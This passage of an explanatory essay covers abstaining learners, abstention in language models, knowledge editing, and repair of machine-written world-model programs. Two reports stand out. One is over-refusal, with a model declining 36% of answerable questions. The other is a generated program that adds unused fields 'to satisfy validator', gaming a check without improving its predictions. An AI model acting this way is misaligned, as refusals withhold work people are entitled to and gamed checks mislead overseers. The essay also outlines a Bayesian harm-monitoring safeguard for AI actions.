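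Errors in the data also break the simple version, as they do any version space. KWIK learners for noisy data have to abstain more often. For example, a learner estimating how often a biased coin lands heads says "I don't know" until it has seen enough tosses, then answers with the fraction that landed heads. Under the standard formula, it must abstain 185 times to get within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence, and more than 18,000 times to get within 0.01. Without noise, it would observe the probability directly and need to abstain only once.

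Even with a suitable class and perfect data, the learner may have to abstain too often to be useful. Suppose the rule to be learned is that an example is positive when every attribute on some list is present. With n attributes to choose from, a learner that guesses "negative" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to abstain a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2). With 100 attributes, the limit on mistakes is 101, while 2^(n/2) is about a million billion.

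*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) gives a starker case, in which exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs is positive. A learner that always answers "negative" makes one mistake, which shows it which input is positive. If no mistakes are allowed, the learner might have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times, because until then any unseen input could be the positive one.

Allowing a few mistakes can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. In a method that Balsubramani describes, the learner gives the majority answer of the surviving rules if only a small minority disagrees, and otherwise abstains. A mistake leaves few rules, because only the minority was right, and an abstention always eliminates many. With up to k mistakes allowed, the number of abstentions is at most (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)). For a class of 2²⁰ rules, about a million, the limits are as follows.

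| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 304 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 80 |

Storing a million rules is easy, but many classes contain far too many to store. Both versions of enumeration then need a shortcut, such as the arithmetic on road labels.

### How many questions can the learner still answer?

KWIK learners keep learning while they make predictions. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the more usual setting, in which a learner trains once on m labelled examples and then classifies new cases from the same source. Such a learner can always avoid errors by never answering, so the important measure is its coverage, the share of inputs on which it answers.

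El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that answering only where the version space is unanimous gives the highest coverage of any method that is certain to make no errors. On any other input, two surviving rules disagree. Both fit the data, so either could be the true one, and any answer would be wrong under at least one of them.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of inputs that the learner has to refuse is at most

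(|H| × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

For the 20 rules about the bar, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is (13.9 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 1.7%. The earlier bound on error was also 1.7% with 1,000 examples, but for about a million rules, because it contains ln|H| where this one contains |H| itself. Bringing the bound on refusals down to 1.7% for a million rules would take roughly 43 million examples, if there are at least a million possible inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that in the worst case no guarantee can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

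For infinite classes, there may be no guarantee of coverage. Suppose the class consists of all straight lines that could separate two groups of points, and the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. The surviving lines agree only inside polygons whose corners are training points. Each arc touches its polygon only at those corners, so the learner has to refuse practically every new point, however many examples it has seen. This arrangement is artificial. If the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, coverage approaches 100% as the data grow.

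The learner doesn't have to store all these lines. To decide about a new point, it adds the point to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, and each time runs a standard computation to check whether a line can separate the two groups. If a line can separate them both times, the data are consistent with either label and the learner abstains.

El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extended the strategy to noisy data, where there may be no rule that fits every example. The learner keeps every rule whose training error is within a set margin of the lowest. The margin is wide enough that the best rule in the class is very probably among those kept. Where all the kept rules agree, the learner gives the same answer as the best rule. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one, because the best rule may itself be wrong.

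Their practical version measures how much the training error rises when the learner has to give a new point the opposite label. If it hardly rises, the data provide little evidence about that point's label and the learner should abstain. El-Yaniv and Wiener compared this with the common method of refusing points close to the boundary between the classes, using six medical datasets and 100 training examples at a time. Their method was significantly better on five datasets and no different on the sixth. On the Pima dataset, the common method's error never fell below 8%, however many cases it refused, while the error of their method fell steadily to zero. Their method was also much slower, because it has to retrain for every new point.

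### When an adversary adds inputs

In recent theory, a learner receives T inputs, some from a fixed source and some from an adversary, and isn't told which are which. The labels are always correct. Mistakes on any input count against the learner, but abstentions count only on inputs from the fixed source, because abstaining is the right response to the adversary's inputs.

Results in this setting depend on the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method that works for every class with a finite VC dimension when the learner doesn't know the ordinary source, as long as the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. The paper also proved that a learner has to trade mistakes against needless abstentions. Even for some classes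 of VC dimension 1, an adversary can force any learner to expect either 31 mistakes or 500 needless abstentions over a million inputs.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) closed the gap between what methods achieved and what Yu and Blanchard had shown to be impossible. When mistakes and needless abstentions are balanced, the best possible number of each grows like √(dT), where d is the VC dimension and T is the number of inputs. The problem is far easier if the learner knows the source of the ordinary inputs. For d = 1 and a million inputs, the paper's method then makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, no more than two needless abstentions.

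In the method for a known source, the learner considers how much uncertainty would remain under each possible label for the new input. If a lot would remain under both, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so that a mistake removes a lot of it. Like enumeration, this method requires the true rule to be in the class.

### Confidence scores in neural networks

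A trained network is a single rule, so a system that uses one can't decide when to abstain by comparing the answers of several rules. It usually uses a confidence score instead. An image classifier, for example, gives each class a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1, and the system abstains when the highest number is below a threshold.

If a network is right on 80% of inputs and its scores rank every correct answer above every wrong one, it could answer that 80% without error and abstain on the rest. Real networks fall short of this because their scores rank some wrong answers above correct ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, traced the shortfall to causes including labels that nobody could predict from the input, models too simple for the task, scores that put inputs in the wrong order, limited data,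 and test inputs that differ from the training data.

Engineers often try to improve abstention by recalibrating scores, so that answers with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot showed that this rarely helps. If recalibration changes the scores 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 to 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the order stays the same, so a system that refuses the least certain third still refuses the same input. Methods that can change the order, such as combining several models, do better.

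An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points, and a system can abstain when its members disagree. This resembles a version space, but a handful of networks is a small sample of the functions that fit the data, and all of them may extrapolate in the same way. Rocha and colleagues found this with the function 1/r². At distances beyond the training data, all members of an ordinary ensemble continued in similar straight lines, more because of their shared design than because of evidence about the function. Their disagreement was therefore only 9% of the ensemble's error.

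*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) applies the disagreement rule inside a network. The method keeps the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and considers every final stage that fits the labelled images and whose scores change no faster than a set limit. Suppose that "cat" outscores every other class by 2 on a labelled image of a cat, and that these margins can change by at most 1 per unit of distance between images. Then every permitted final stage must also classify any image less than 2 units away as a cat. The system answers only when such limits rule out every class but one.

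On 10,000 test photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, labelling just 50 was enough to make every permitted final stage of the network agree on up to 80% of the photographs. Coverage was 51% when the 50 were chosen at random, and 14% when they were chosen by a common method that picks photographs as far apart as possible. The network had also learned its features from a separate training set, so it did not rely on the 50 labels alone. The guarantee is that the final stages agree, not that their answer is correct. If the features place a dog among the cats, every permitted final stage may call it a cat.

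### Far from the data, but already settled

Rocha and colleagues designed an experiment to show that distance from the training data is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer. The function to learn was sin(x² + y²), which depends only on the distance r from the centre and oscillates between −1 and 1 faster as r grows. The learners trained on 1,200 points in a quarter circle, with r between 1 and 2.2, and then had to predict the function for r between 2.2 and 4.

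The sine repeats whenever r² increases by 2π, or about 6.28. In the training data, r² runs from 1 to 4.84. A test point with r² = 8 lies outside this range, but the function has the same value there as at r² = 8 − 6.28 = 1.72, which lies inside it. For a test point with r² = 6, no shift by a multiple of 2π gives a value inside the range.

| Distance r | r² | Does it repeat a training value? |
|---|---|---|
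| 2.2 to 2.70 | 4.84 to 7.28 | no |
| 2.70 to 3.34 | 7.28 to 11.12 | yes |
| 3.34 to 3.68 | 11.12 to 13.57 | no |
| 3.68 to 4 | 13.57 to 16 | yes |

By this test, the data determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries. A program that searched through formulas built from a fixed set of operations found sin(x² + y²) from the training points alone. Its error on those queries was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

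An ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.43 on the same queries and 4.21 on the rest. The function stays between −1 and 1, so answering 0 every time would have given a much smaller error. The networks disagreed by only about a quarter of their error, so their disagreement understated the error in both groups.

The usual warning signs tended to be higher for settled queries than for unsettled ones, when they should have been lower. Settled queries were on average further from the training data, at a distance of 1.16 against 0.82 for unsettled ones, and the networks disagreed more about them. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled query, the settled one has the higher distance score 69% of the time and the higher disagreement score 67% of the time. A detector that abstained far from the data abstained on all the distant queries, including the 56.3% that had an answer.

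Fitting the training data better didn't solve the problem. Rocha and colleagues also trained networks built from sine waves, which suit this function. These networks had training errors six to more than a hundred times lower than a ReLU network's, but their errors at new distances were still between 1.10 and 1.31, and the network that fitted the training data best was among the worst at extrapolating.

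### How much does one experiment show?

The experiment proves by counterexample that distance and disagreement can't always identify the questions that data leave open. But the function was chosen so that settled and unsettled regions alternate, and most of the settled ones happen to lie further out. The result doesn't show how often this happens in practice. For a function that doesn't repeat, inputs further away may well be harder to settle, and a distance score would then help identify them.

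Which queries count as "settled by the data" also depends on what the learner assumes. The training points cover only 61% of one cycle, so they don't show that the function repeats. The learner predicts repetition because sine is among its permitted operations. A learner that allowed other continuations would have to count every distant query as open. The figure of 56.3% applies to a learner that trusts the cycle but not the exact shape of the curve. A learner that fully trusts the formula can answer the other 43.7% too, because sin(x² + y²) is correct everywhere.

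Rocha and colleagues accept that what data can settle depends on the hypothesis class, and regard this as their main point. When they removed sine from the list of operations as a test, the search returned a wrong formula without any warning. This formula still beat its rivals by more than twice the margin required by their statistical measure, so anyone comparing only the candidates would have accepted it. The formula's poor fit showed that it was wrong, because the error was far larger than rounding would produce. A poor fit would be harder to recognise with real measurements, which contain noise.

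As in the routes example, the advantage didn't depend on discrete rules. Rocha and colleagues also fitted a wave whose height, frequency and starting point could vary continuously. The fitted wave stood out from its nearest rival as clearly as the formula from the discrete search did. A network that blended similar waves by gradient descent showed no such separation.

### Abstention in language models

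A language model has no list of surviving rules to check, and "I don't know" is another kind of text that it may or may not have learned to produce. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) distinguishes between withholding answers that are probably wrong and recognising questions that have no answer, for instance because they rest on a false assumption. A model needs both skills, but most methods measure only how uncertain it is about its answer, which isn't enough for both.

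*Know2Guess* (2026) measured abstention in small open models and found that it varied widely. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but it also refused 36% of the questions it should have answered. Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have. Qwen3.5-9B did best overall. It abstained on 92% of the questions where it should have and refused under 6% of those it should have answered, but it answered only 48% of that second group correctly. A model can therefore abstain well and still answer many questions incorrectly. These results from small models don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 abstain.

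Models also differ in how they decline to answer: some responses admit ignorance, while others deny the premise of the question. A denial can amount to claiming that a real event never happened, and for recent events the model has no evidence for that claim. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on material newer than their training data. Without access to documents, they denied the premise in 32.4% of their responses, and denials were more common than admissions of ignorance in 9 of the 14 model families. When the models could search a set of documents once before answering, the denial rate fell to 13.8%, and most families mainly responded that they didn't know.

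Training can improve or worsen these habits. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, on which extra training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a method that gives a model a fixed reward for saying "I don't know" and states the size of the reward in the prompt. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a reward of 0.6 for abstaining makes answering worthwhile only when the model has more than a 60% chance of being right. Similarly, the networks that learned to abstain did so because they lost four points for a wrong answer. In both cases, the behaviour depends on the model's estimate of its own accuracy, which may be unreliable on questions unlike those in training.

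### Judging an action by the most worrying hypothesis

Abstention can also apply to actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a safety check that runs each time an AI system is about to act. The check keeps many hypotheses about how the world works, each with a probability based on the data so far. It sets an upper limit on an action's risk by finding a hypothesis that is still plausible and predicts a high chance of harm.

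A simplified example shows how this differs from taking an average. Suppose three hypotheses remain.

| Hypothesis | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 30% |
| C | 1% | 100% |

The average chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 1, or about 3.8%. A system that accepts risks of up to 5% would go ahead. A cautious system that uses the highest estimate from any hypothesis with a probability of at least 5% would use B's estimate of 30% and refuse. If it considered every hypothesis still possible, C would also block the action. That would be close to the disagreement rule, under which a single surviving rule is enough to prevent an answer, and the system might refuse nearly everything. The plausibility threshold plays the same role as the number of mistakes allowed in relaxed enumeration.

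Bengio and colleagues also suggest keeping several interpretations of the safety instructions themselves, so that a system doesn't commit to a wrong reading of what people meant by harm. They proved limits on the risk for both independent and dependent observations. Turning these limits into a working safeguard is still an open problem, because estimating the probabilities of so many hypotheses takes a great deal of computation. The check also needs to consider the right hypothesis, or one at least as cautious, because it will treat a dangerous action as safe if none of its hypotheses predicts the danger.

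## What happens when the learned rule turns out to be wrong?

Correcting a neural network means changing weights that also produce its other answers, so the correction can also alter answers that were right. Correcting an explicit rule can leave the other rules unchanged, but a person or program first has to work out which rule is wrong.

### Catastrophic forgetting

One gradient step on the point (3, 9) made the straight-line learner wrong about two points it had previously got right. In larger networks, the same effect can wipe out a whole skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated it in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989) by teaching a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. As it learned the second set of sums, it rapidly lost the first.

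During the second stage, the loss measured only errors on the new sums, so errors on 1 + 5 had no effect on the weight updates. Mixing old examples with the new ones helps because the loss then includes errors on both, but it requires keeping the old data and training on it again.

A learner can also keep particular answers unchanged while it corrects another. The line 3x − 2 from before gives 7 at x = 3, where the answer should be 9. Adding 1 to w and subtracting 1 from b produces 4x − 3, which is right at x = 3 and still gives 1 at x = 1, because the two changes cancel there. But the prediction at x = 2 moves from 4 to 5. With two weights, the learner can correct one answer and keep one other unchanged. A network with billions of weights can keep far more answers unchanged, but not all of them.

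### Changing one fact in a language model

Knowledge editing means trying to correct individual facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Many methods treat some of the model's middle layers as a lookup table, in which a subject's name produces a pattern of activity that the next weights turn into information about the subject. Researchers find the relevant layers by altering the activity in one layer at a time and seeing how much the answer changes. Methods such as MEMIT then adjust the weights in those layers so that the same subject leads to the new information. AlphaEdit also protects existing knowledge by allowing only changes that should leave a sample of it intact.

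Edits can still affect facts that have nothing to do with the subject. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, edited facts in three models with five methods and measured how far the output shifted for other facts. The shift was larger when the model's internal patterns for the two facts had overlapped more before the edit. The rank correlation between overlap and shift ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs of facts in the same order. Engineers could therefore use overlap to identify the facts most at risk before making an edit. The researchers chose pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, so the study doesn't show how often an ordinary edit does noticeable damage.

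*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage under more realistic conditions. Five models, each with 4 or 8 billion weights, were given 283 recent findings about which of two cancer treatments works better. The findings arrived in 48 weekly batches. After each batch, the researchers asked the models about the new findings in several ways and tested them on neighbouring facts about other cancers.

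The methods that directly rewrite selected weights did worst. MEMIT raised accuracy on the updated questions by 21 percentage points, while AlphaEdit lowered it by 9. Scores on open-ended questions about the same findings fell by as much as 59 points, and knowledge of neighbouring facts and general abilities both declined substantially. The other methods did less harm.

| Method | Gain on the updated question | Gain on a paraphrase | Neighbouring facts | Earlier updates |
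|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE (separate store of corrections) | +46 | +0.5 | almost unchanged | kept |
| MEMOIR (separate memory) | +60 | +51 | almost unchanged | mostly lost |
| Continued training, three versions | +49 | +36 | slightly worse | partly lost |
| Keyword search, no change to the model | +11 | about 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

GRACE had few side effects because its corrections hardly spread, and it seems to have responded to little besides the original wording of a question. A useful correction has to spread to related questions but not to unrelated ones. If treatment A is worse than treatment B, the model should also answer correctly when asked whether B is better than A. Scores on such reversed questions rose by only 19 points with continued training and 14 with MEMOIR, and no method made meaningful gains when the models had to use a finding in open-ended reasoning or a treatment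 recommendation. The questions were manageable, since putting the right evidence in the prompt raised scores by roughly 20 to 50 points.

### How much damage do edits do?

The damage depends on the material as well as the method. When Thede and colleagues repeated part of their study with simple facts from Wikidata, MEMIT gained 38 points on the updated questions and lost only 1.9 on neighbouring ones.

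The type of model may matter too. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. It reports that an adapted version of MEMIT left average scores on six general tests within 0.5 points of their original values for one model and within 1.8 points for another.

Other measurements are much worse. According to *ManiEdit* (2026), two existing methods reduced a seven-billion-weight model to almost zero accuracy on three standard language tests after only 100 edits, and a third did so by 500. The paper's own method stayed within one or two percentage points of the unedited model. Developers of a new method have an interest in showing that its rivals fail, so the size of this gap may be exaggerated.

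Part of the explanation may be how training teaches a model a new answer. Raising that answer's probability means lowering the probabilities of other answers, and the training objective may not specify how those others should change relative to one another. *KLOD* (2026) links the side effects of repeated editing to this lack of constraint, because small unintended shifts can add up over many edits.

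Newer methods try to avoid changing weights that the model needs for other tasks. *FisherEdit* (2026) penalises changes to the weights that most strongly affect the model's predictions, as measured by Fisher information. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores edits in a separate memory tied to short sequences of words, and penalises large changes to entries that many texts share. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

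A correction can fail even when its side effects are limited. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that single edits by MEMIT succeeded 93% of the time in the usual tests on one dataset, but only 55% in tests closer to real use. Later training can also undo an edit. In the worst case in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit changes fell from 93% to 50% after the model was trained on something else.

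All these experiments used fairly small models, and none shows how well the strongest models of late 2026 would tolerate editing.

### Repairing a program

*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises explicit rules. The system learns from recordings of an agent in seven text environments, including a maze, an online shop and the word game Wordle. Each recording lists what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw next. A language model uses these recordings to write an executable world model, a Python program that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The program keeps a record of the current situation, called a "belief". It has separate functions for reading an observation, updating the belief after an action, and turning the new belief into predicted text.

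PatchWorld writes and revises the program as follows.

1. It groups the recorded steps by type of action and type of result, then picks up to 60 from across the groups. This ensures that failed actions appear alongside successful ones.
2. A language model writes a complete program from these examples.
3. PatchWorld replays a second set of recordings, the validation set, and compares each of the program's predictions with what actually happened.
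4. It labels every mismatch by type, such as a crash, a misread observation, a wrong belief or wrong wording. These are the counterexamples, and the more serious types add more to the program's error score.
5. The language model receives the program, a summary of the main failures and the 16 most serious counterexamples. It writes four complete replacements.
6. The best replacement takes over only if it lowers the error score on the whole validation set. Otherwise the search stops.

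Steps 3 to 6 can repeat up to 15 times. The last step guards against a common failure in program repair, in which a change fixes the examples shown but breaks something else. This protection is limited because the counterexamples come from the same validation set used to decide whether to accept the repair. A repair could fit that set too closely, so Bai and colleagues measured the final results on a third set.

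In the maze environment, for example, the first program treated any observation containing the word "Success" as the end of the game, but the opening text of every maze included a worked example containing that word. After the action "move right", the recording showed a new position with a wall above it, while the program predicted success or left out the walls. The accepted repair made the test for the end of the game stricter and kept the walls in the prediction when a wall blocked a move. Validation errors fell from 127 to 109.

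Repair cut validation errors across all seven environments from 17,510 to 3,741 when the language model was Qwen3-Coder-480B. The reduction ranged from 99% in a science simulation to 6% in Wordle. With another model, which wrote a weaker starting program, the overall reduction was only 12%. No program reached zero errors. The maze program that Bai and colleagues print still has a fault that anyone who knows Python can find in the code. When the agent moves to a new square, the program updates the position but keeps the walls from the old square.

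### Better predictions and worse decisions

Bai and colleagues then tested whether the programs helped an agent act. At each step, a language model proposed up to five actions, and the system added others that the environment offered, up to a total of eight. The world model predicted the immediate result of each action, and a language model used the predictions to choose one, a method called one-step lookahead. The table compares success with the accuracy of the predicted text, measured by its word overlap with the actual text (1 is a perfect match).

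| What predicted the results | Word overlap | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the agent simply acted | none | 74.4 |
| A language model given three examples | 0.64 | 75.7 |
| Word2World, a language model trained to predict | 0.85 | 63.5 |
| PatchWorld's program | 0.57 | 76.4 |
| The same system with a lookup table added | 0.69 | 72.9 |

PatchWorld's program had the highest success rate, although its lead over the prompted language model was within the variation between runs. The program used no tokens (pieces of text) to make its predictions, while the prompted model generated or read about 64,000 per task. On household tasks, however, the agent succeeded less often with the program (6%) than without lookahead (17.5%).

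The most accurate predictor, Word2World, led to the worst decisions. An accurate model can still lead to bad decisions because much of the text is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose two actions each produce a 50-word description, differing only in whether a door is "open" or "locked". A model that predicts "open" for both gets 99 of the 100 words right but gives the agent no reason to prefer either action. A model that gets half the words wrong but predicts the door correctly is more useful.

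The lookup table gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It stored the exact text that followed particular observations and actions in the training recordings. Using it raised word overlap and lowered success by 3.5 points, but about two-thirds of that fall came from the maze, where success dropped from 100% to 83.3%. The whole dataset had only 26 mazes, and one failure in six would give 83.3%.

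### Which assumption failed?

The maze error at first looked like a mistake about how movement works, but the fault was in how the program read the text. This is an example of the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a hypothesis yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone doesn't show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs.

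In the nineteenth century, astronomers twice had to decide whether a failed prediction meant that Newton's laws were wrong or that some other assumption was. Uranus did not move as the laws predicted because astronomers had wrongly assumed there were no more planets, and they found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some astronomers proposed another unseen planet. This time Newton's law of gravity was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915.

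Gradient descent spreads each correction over all the weights that contributed to the error, whereas a system that revises rules has to choose which rule to change. PatchWorld's error labels narrow the options. On average, 53% of the errors that remained after repair concerned the wording of the prediction, 28% the effects of actions, 14% actions that the program couldn't handle, and 5% misreadings of the text. A label shows where a mismatch appeared, but the cause may lie earlier in the program.

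Noise is a second difficulty. If one recorded observation in a hundred is wrong, a true rule has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing 100 tests, so a learner that deletes a rule at its first failure will usually delete the true one. PatchWorld avoids this by comparing programs' total error scores. Deleting every program with a counterexample would have left it with none in any of the seven environments. But tolerating errors also lets false rules survive, such as the one about walls.

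A third difficulty is that a learner can save a false rule by adding an exception for each counterexample. GPT-4 did this when it patched its rules for editing lists instead of replacing them. PatchWorld's lookup table does it on a larger scale, by storing particular outcomes without explaining them. A repair can also satisfy a check without improving the predictions. The household program contains five empty fields under the comment "Adding latent belief fields to satisfy validator" but never uses them for prediction.

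Limiting the number of exceptions makes a rule testable again. No observation can refute "all but finitely many swans are white", but a fourth black swan refutes "at most three swans are black". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the vaguer claim is equivalent to saying that at most one swan is black, or at most two, or at most three, and so on without end. An inquirer can test these precise claims in order, moving to the next whenever a new black swan refutes the current one.

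### Giving rules weights instead of deleting them

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, found a way to make rejection gradual while keeping the rules explicit. Their system, PoE-World, learns video games. A language model writes hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity. One might state that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player two units to the left. Each program has a weight, and the system combines them with the formula

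probability of an outcome ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

where p₁ is the probability that the first program gives to the outcome and θ₁ is that program's weight. The symbol ∝ means that the system rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Each program makes a definite prediction, so the system adds some noise to allow for other outcomes. Suppose the player can fall, stay level or rise, and one program predicts falling while another predicts staying level. With the noise added, each program gives a probability of 80% to its own prediction and 10% to each of the other two outcomes. If both programs have a weight of 1, the combined prediction gives falling and staying level 47% each. If the first has a weight of 2 and the second 0.5, it gives falling 94%. A program with a weight of 0 has no effect on the combined prediction.

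PoE-World represents its rules as discrete programs with continuous weights. It uses gradient-based fitting to find the weights that make the recorded events most probable, removes programs whose weights fall below a threshold, and repeats the process when new recordings arrive. One surprising event lowers a program's weight without necessarily removing it, and rival rules can stay in the system together. A program that makes no prediction about the player's height, for example, has no effect on that part of the result, so a mistake about skulls doesn't disturb the rules for jumping.

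On the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, PoE-World started from less than a minute of recorded play that scored no points. With a planning program, it collected the first key in five of nine attempts. A network trained by trial and error never scored, even after 20 million steps, but in Pong it ended up far ahead of PoE-World. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also compared PoE-World with WorldCoder, which writes a single program for the whole game. WorldCoder's program for *Montezuma's Revenge* let the player fly and included bullets that aren't in the game. It offered no way to reduce the influence of only the faulty parts. These results depend on a separate program that turns each image into a list of objects, which the researchers had to adapt by hand for each game.

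A simpler graded method gives each hypothesis a support score. *FGSS-BO* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to choosing experiments when each one is expensive. A language model proposes hypotheses such as "starting from this recipe, less of ingredient A will improve the result". Where possible, the system tests a hypothesis by changing only the ingredient it names and comparing the result with that of the original recipe. This reduces the Duhem–Quine problem, because fewer other changes could explain the difference.

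The support score lies between 0 and 1. A clear improvement raises it by a fixed step, a clear deterioration lowers it, and a difference too small to matter leaves it unchanged. A poorly matched comparison counts for less. If the step is 0.2 and a comparison counts for half, one success moves the score from 0.5 to 0.6. The score also declines if the hypothesis goes untested for a while, and the system retires hypotheses that fail repeatedly. If the language model changes what a hypothesis recommends, the system treats the new version as a separate hypothesis, so it doesn't inherit the old one's successes.

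Chen and colleagues point out that the scores are not probabilities. The evidence that the scores help is also weak. In a search based on past laboratory data, FGSS-BO found better settings for growing retinal cells than the system it extends, but a version that kept only a running summary in prose did almost as well. Turning off the tests made no clear difference. The clearest benefit is that a person can see which hypotheses the system tried and why it dropped them.

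### Counting changes of mind

A learner that revises its rules may never stop revising them. Formal learning theory, a branch of philosophy and computer science, studies which methods eventually settle on the truth and how many times they change their answer before they do.

An inquirer who asserts "all ravens are black" after seeing a single black raven is using what learning theorists call a bold method. A sceptical method concludes only what the observations prove, so it never makes a mistake, much like the KWIK learners that abstain until their data settle a question. But if all ravens really are black, no number of observations proves it, and the sceptic never answers. The bold method always reaches the right answer eventually, although the inquirer may never be certain of it.

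The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a contrary method, which predicts that a non-black raven will appear after black ones have been observed. To be reliable, this method must eventually drop this prediction if only black ravens appear.

| Method | If all ravens are black | If a raven of another colour appears |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | right from the start | one change of mind at most |
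| Sceptical | never answers | answers correctly, no change of mind |
| Contrary | one change of mind | two changes of mind, if it had already given in |

The contrary method also makes a worse kind of change, from a true answer to a false one, which learning theorists call a regressive change of mind. If a white raven appears late, the method will have started with the true answer, switched to the false one and then had to switch back. The bold method never makes a regressive change here.

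Counting changes of mind gives a reason to prefer simple rules without assuming that the world is simple. Suppose a learner knows that the answer has the form ax² + bx + c and always chooses the formula of lowest degree that fits. After (1, 1) it chooses the constant 1, after (2, 4) the line 3x − 2, and after (3, 9) the curve x². It never needs more than two changes. A learner that started with a curve might have to switch to a line and later to a different curve. This measure suits learners with separate hypotheses better than those with continuous weights, because continuous weights can change slightly at every step, as they did in the gradient learner that needed about 25,000 steps to approach x².

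A learner with noisy data may need to return to a hypothesis it has dropped. In *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Leshem (2026) builds on the statistician Thomas Cover's method for identifying the true average of a stream of measurements when that average is a fraction, such as 1/2. The method lists all fractions in a fixed order. At intervals, it takes the average so far, allows a margin of error that shrinks as data accumulate, and names the first fraction on the list within that margin. A run of unlucky measurements can push the true fraction out of the margin, but more data will bring it back. With probability 1, the method makes only finitely many mistakes. Leshem proved that a computer can test in this way whether the average belongs to a given set of fractions only if a program can also decide whether each fraction is in the set, changing its answer for that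 fraction only finitely many times.

### All-or-none learning in people

Rule changes are easy to count in a program that prints its current rule. Psychologists have to infer people's rule changes from their answers, and in the 1960s they found ways to do so.

A smooth learning curve for a group can't show that anyone in it learned gradually. Suppose people sort cards into two categories, and the correct rule depends on one feature, such as colour. If they learn by testing hypotheses, they guess with 50% accuracy while they have the wrong feature, choose another after an error, and make no more errors once they choose colour. If each new choice has a 20% chance of being right, 10% of those still searching find the rule on each trial, so the group's average error rate on trial n is 0.5 × 0.9^(n − 1). The formula is the same if everyone instead improves gradually, with an error rate that starts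 at 50% and falls by a tenth on each trial. Under either account, average accuracy is 50% on the first trial and about 83% on the eleventh.

In each person's record, accuracy before the last error should rise if learning is gradual and stay at 50% if it is all-or-none. Gordon Bower and Tom Trabasso found that it stayed near 50%. This alone doesn't rule out gradual learning, because progress might build up without affecting people's answers until it crosses some threshold.

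*Reversals Prior to Solution in Concept Identification* (1963) describes an experiment that tested whether people learn a rule gradually or all at once. Every second time a person gave a wrong answer, the experimenter swapped the two groups on the spot and called the answer right. If red cards had belonged in group A, they now belonged in group B, until the next swap. If people learned gradually, each swap would turn their progress towards "red means A" into a handicap, so they should take much longer to solve the problem. Someone still testing shape or size would have no such progress to lose. People whose groups were swapped heard "wrong" about as many times before solving the problem as people whose groups never changed, as the all-or-none account predicts.

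The participants were adults solving puzzles with simple rules, and the result doesn't extend to skills such as riding a bicycle. The simplest version of the account also assumed that people forget which hypotheses they have already rejected. Marvin Levine tested this in *Hypothesis Behavior by Humans During Discrimination Learning* (1966) by inserting several trials without feedback, during which a person's answers revealed their current hypothesis. People nearly always kept a hypothesis after hearing "right" and usually changed it after hearing "wrong". They also remembered some of what earlier trials had ruled out. They therefore fall between a learner that starts over after each error and one that keeps a full version space.

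## Does a trained network already contain rules, and can anyone read them?

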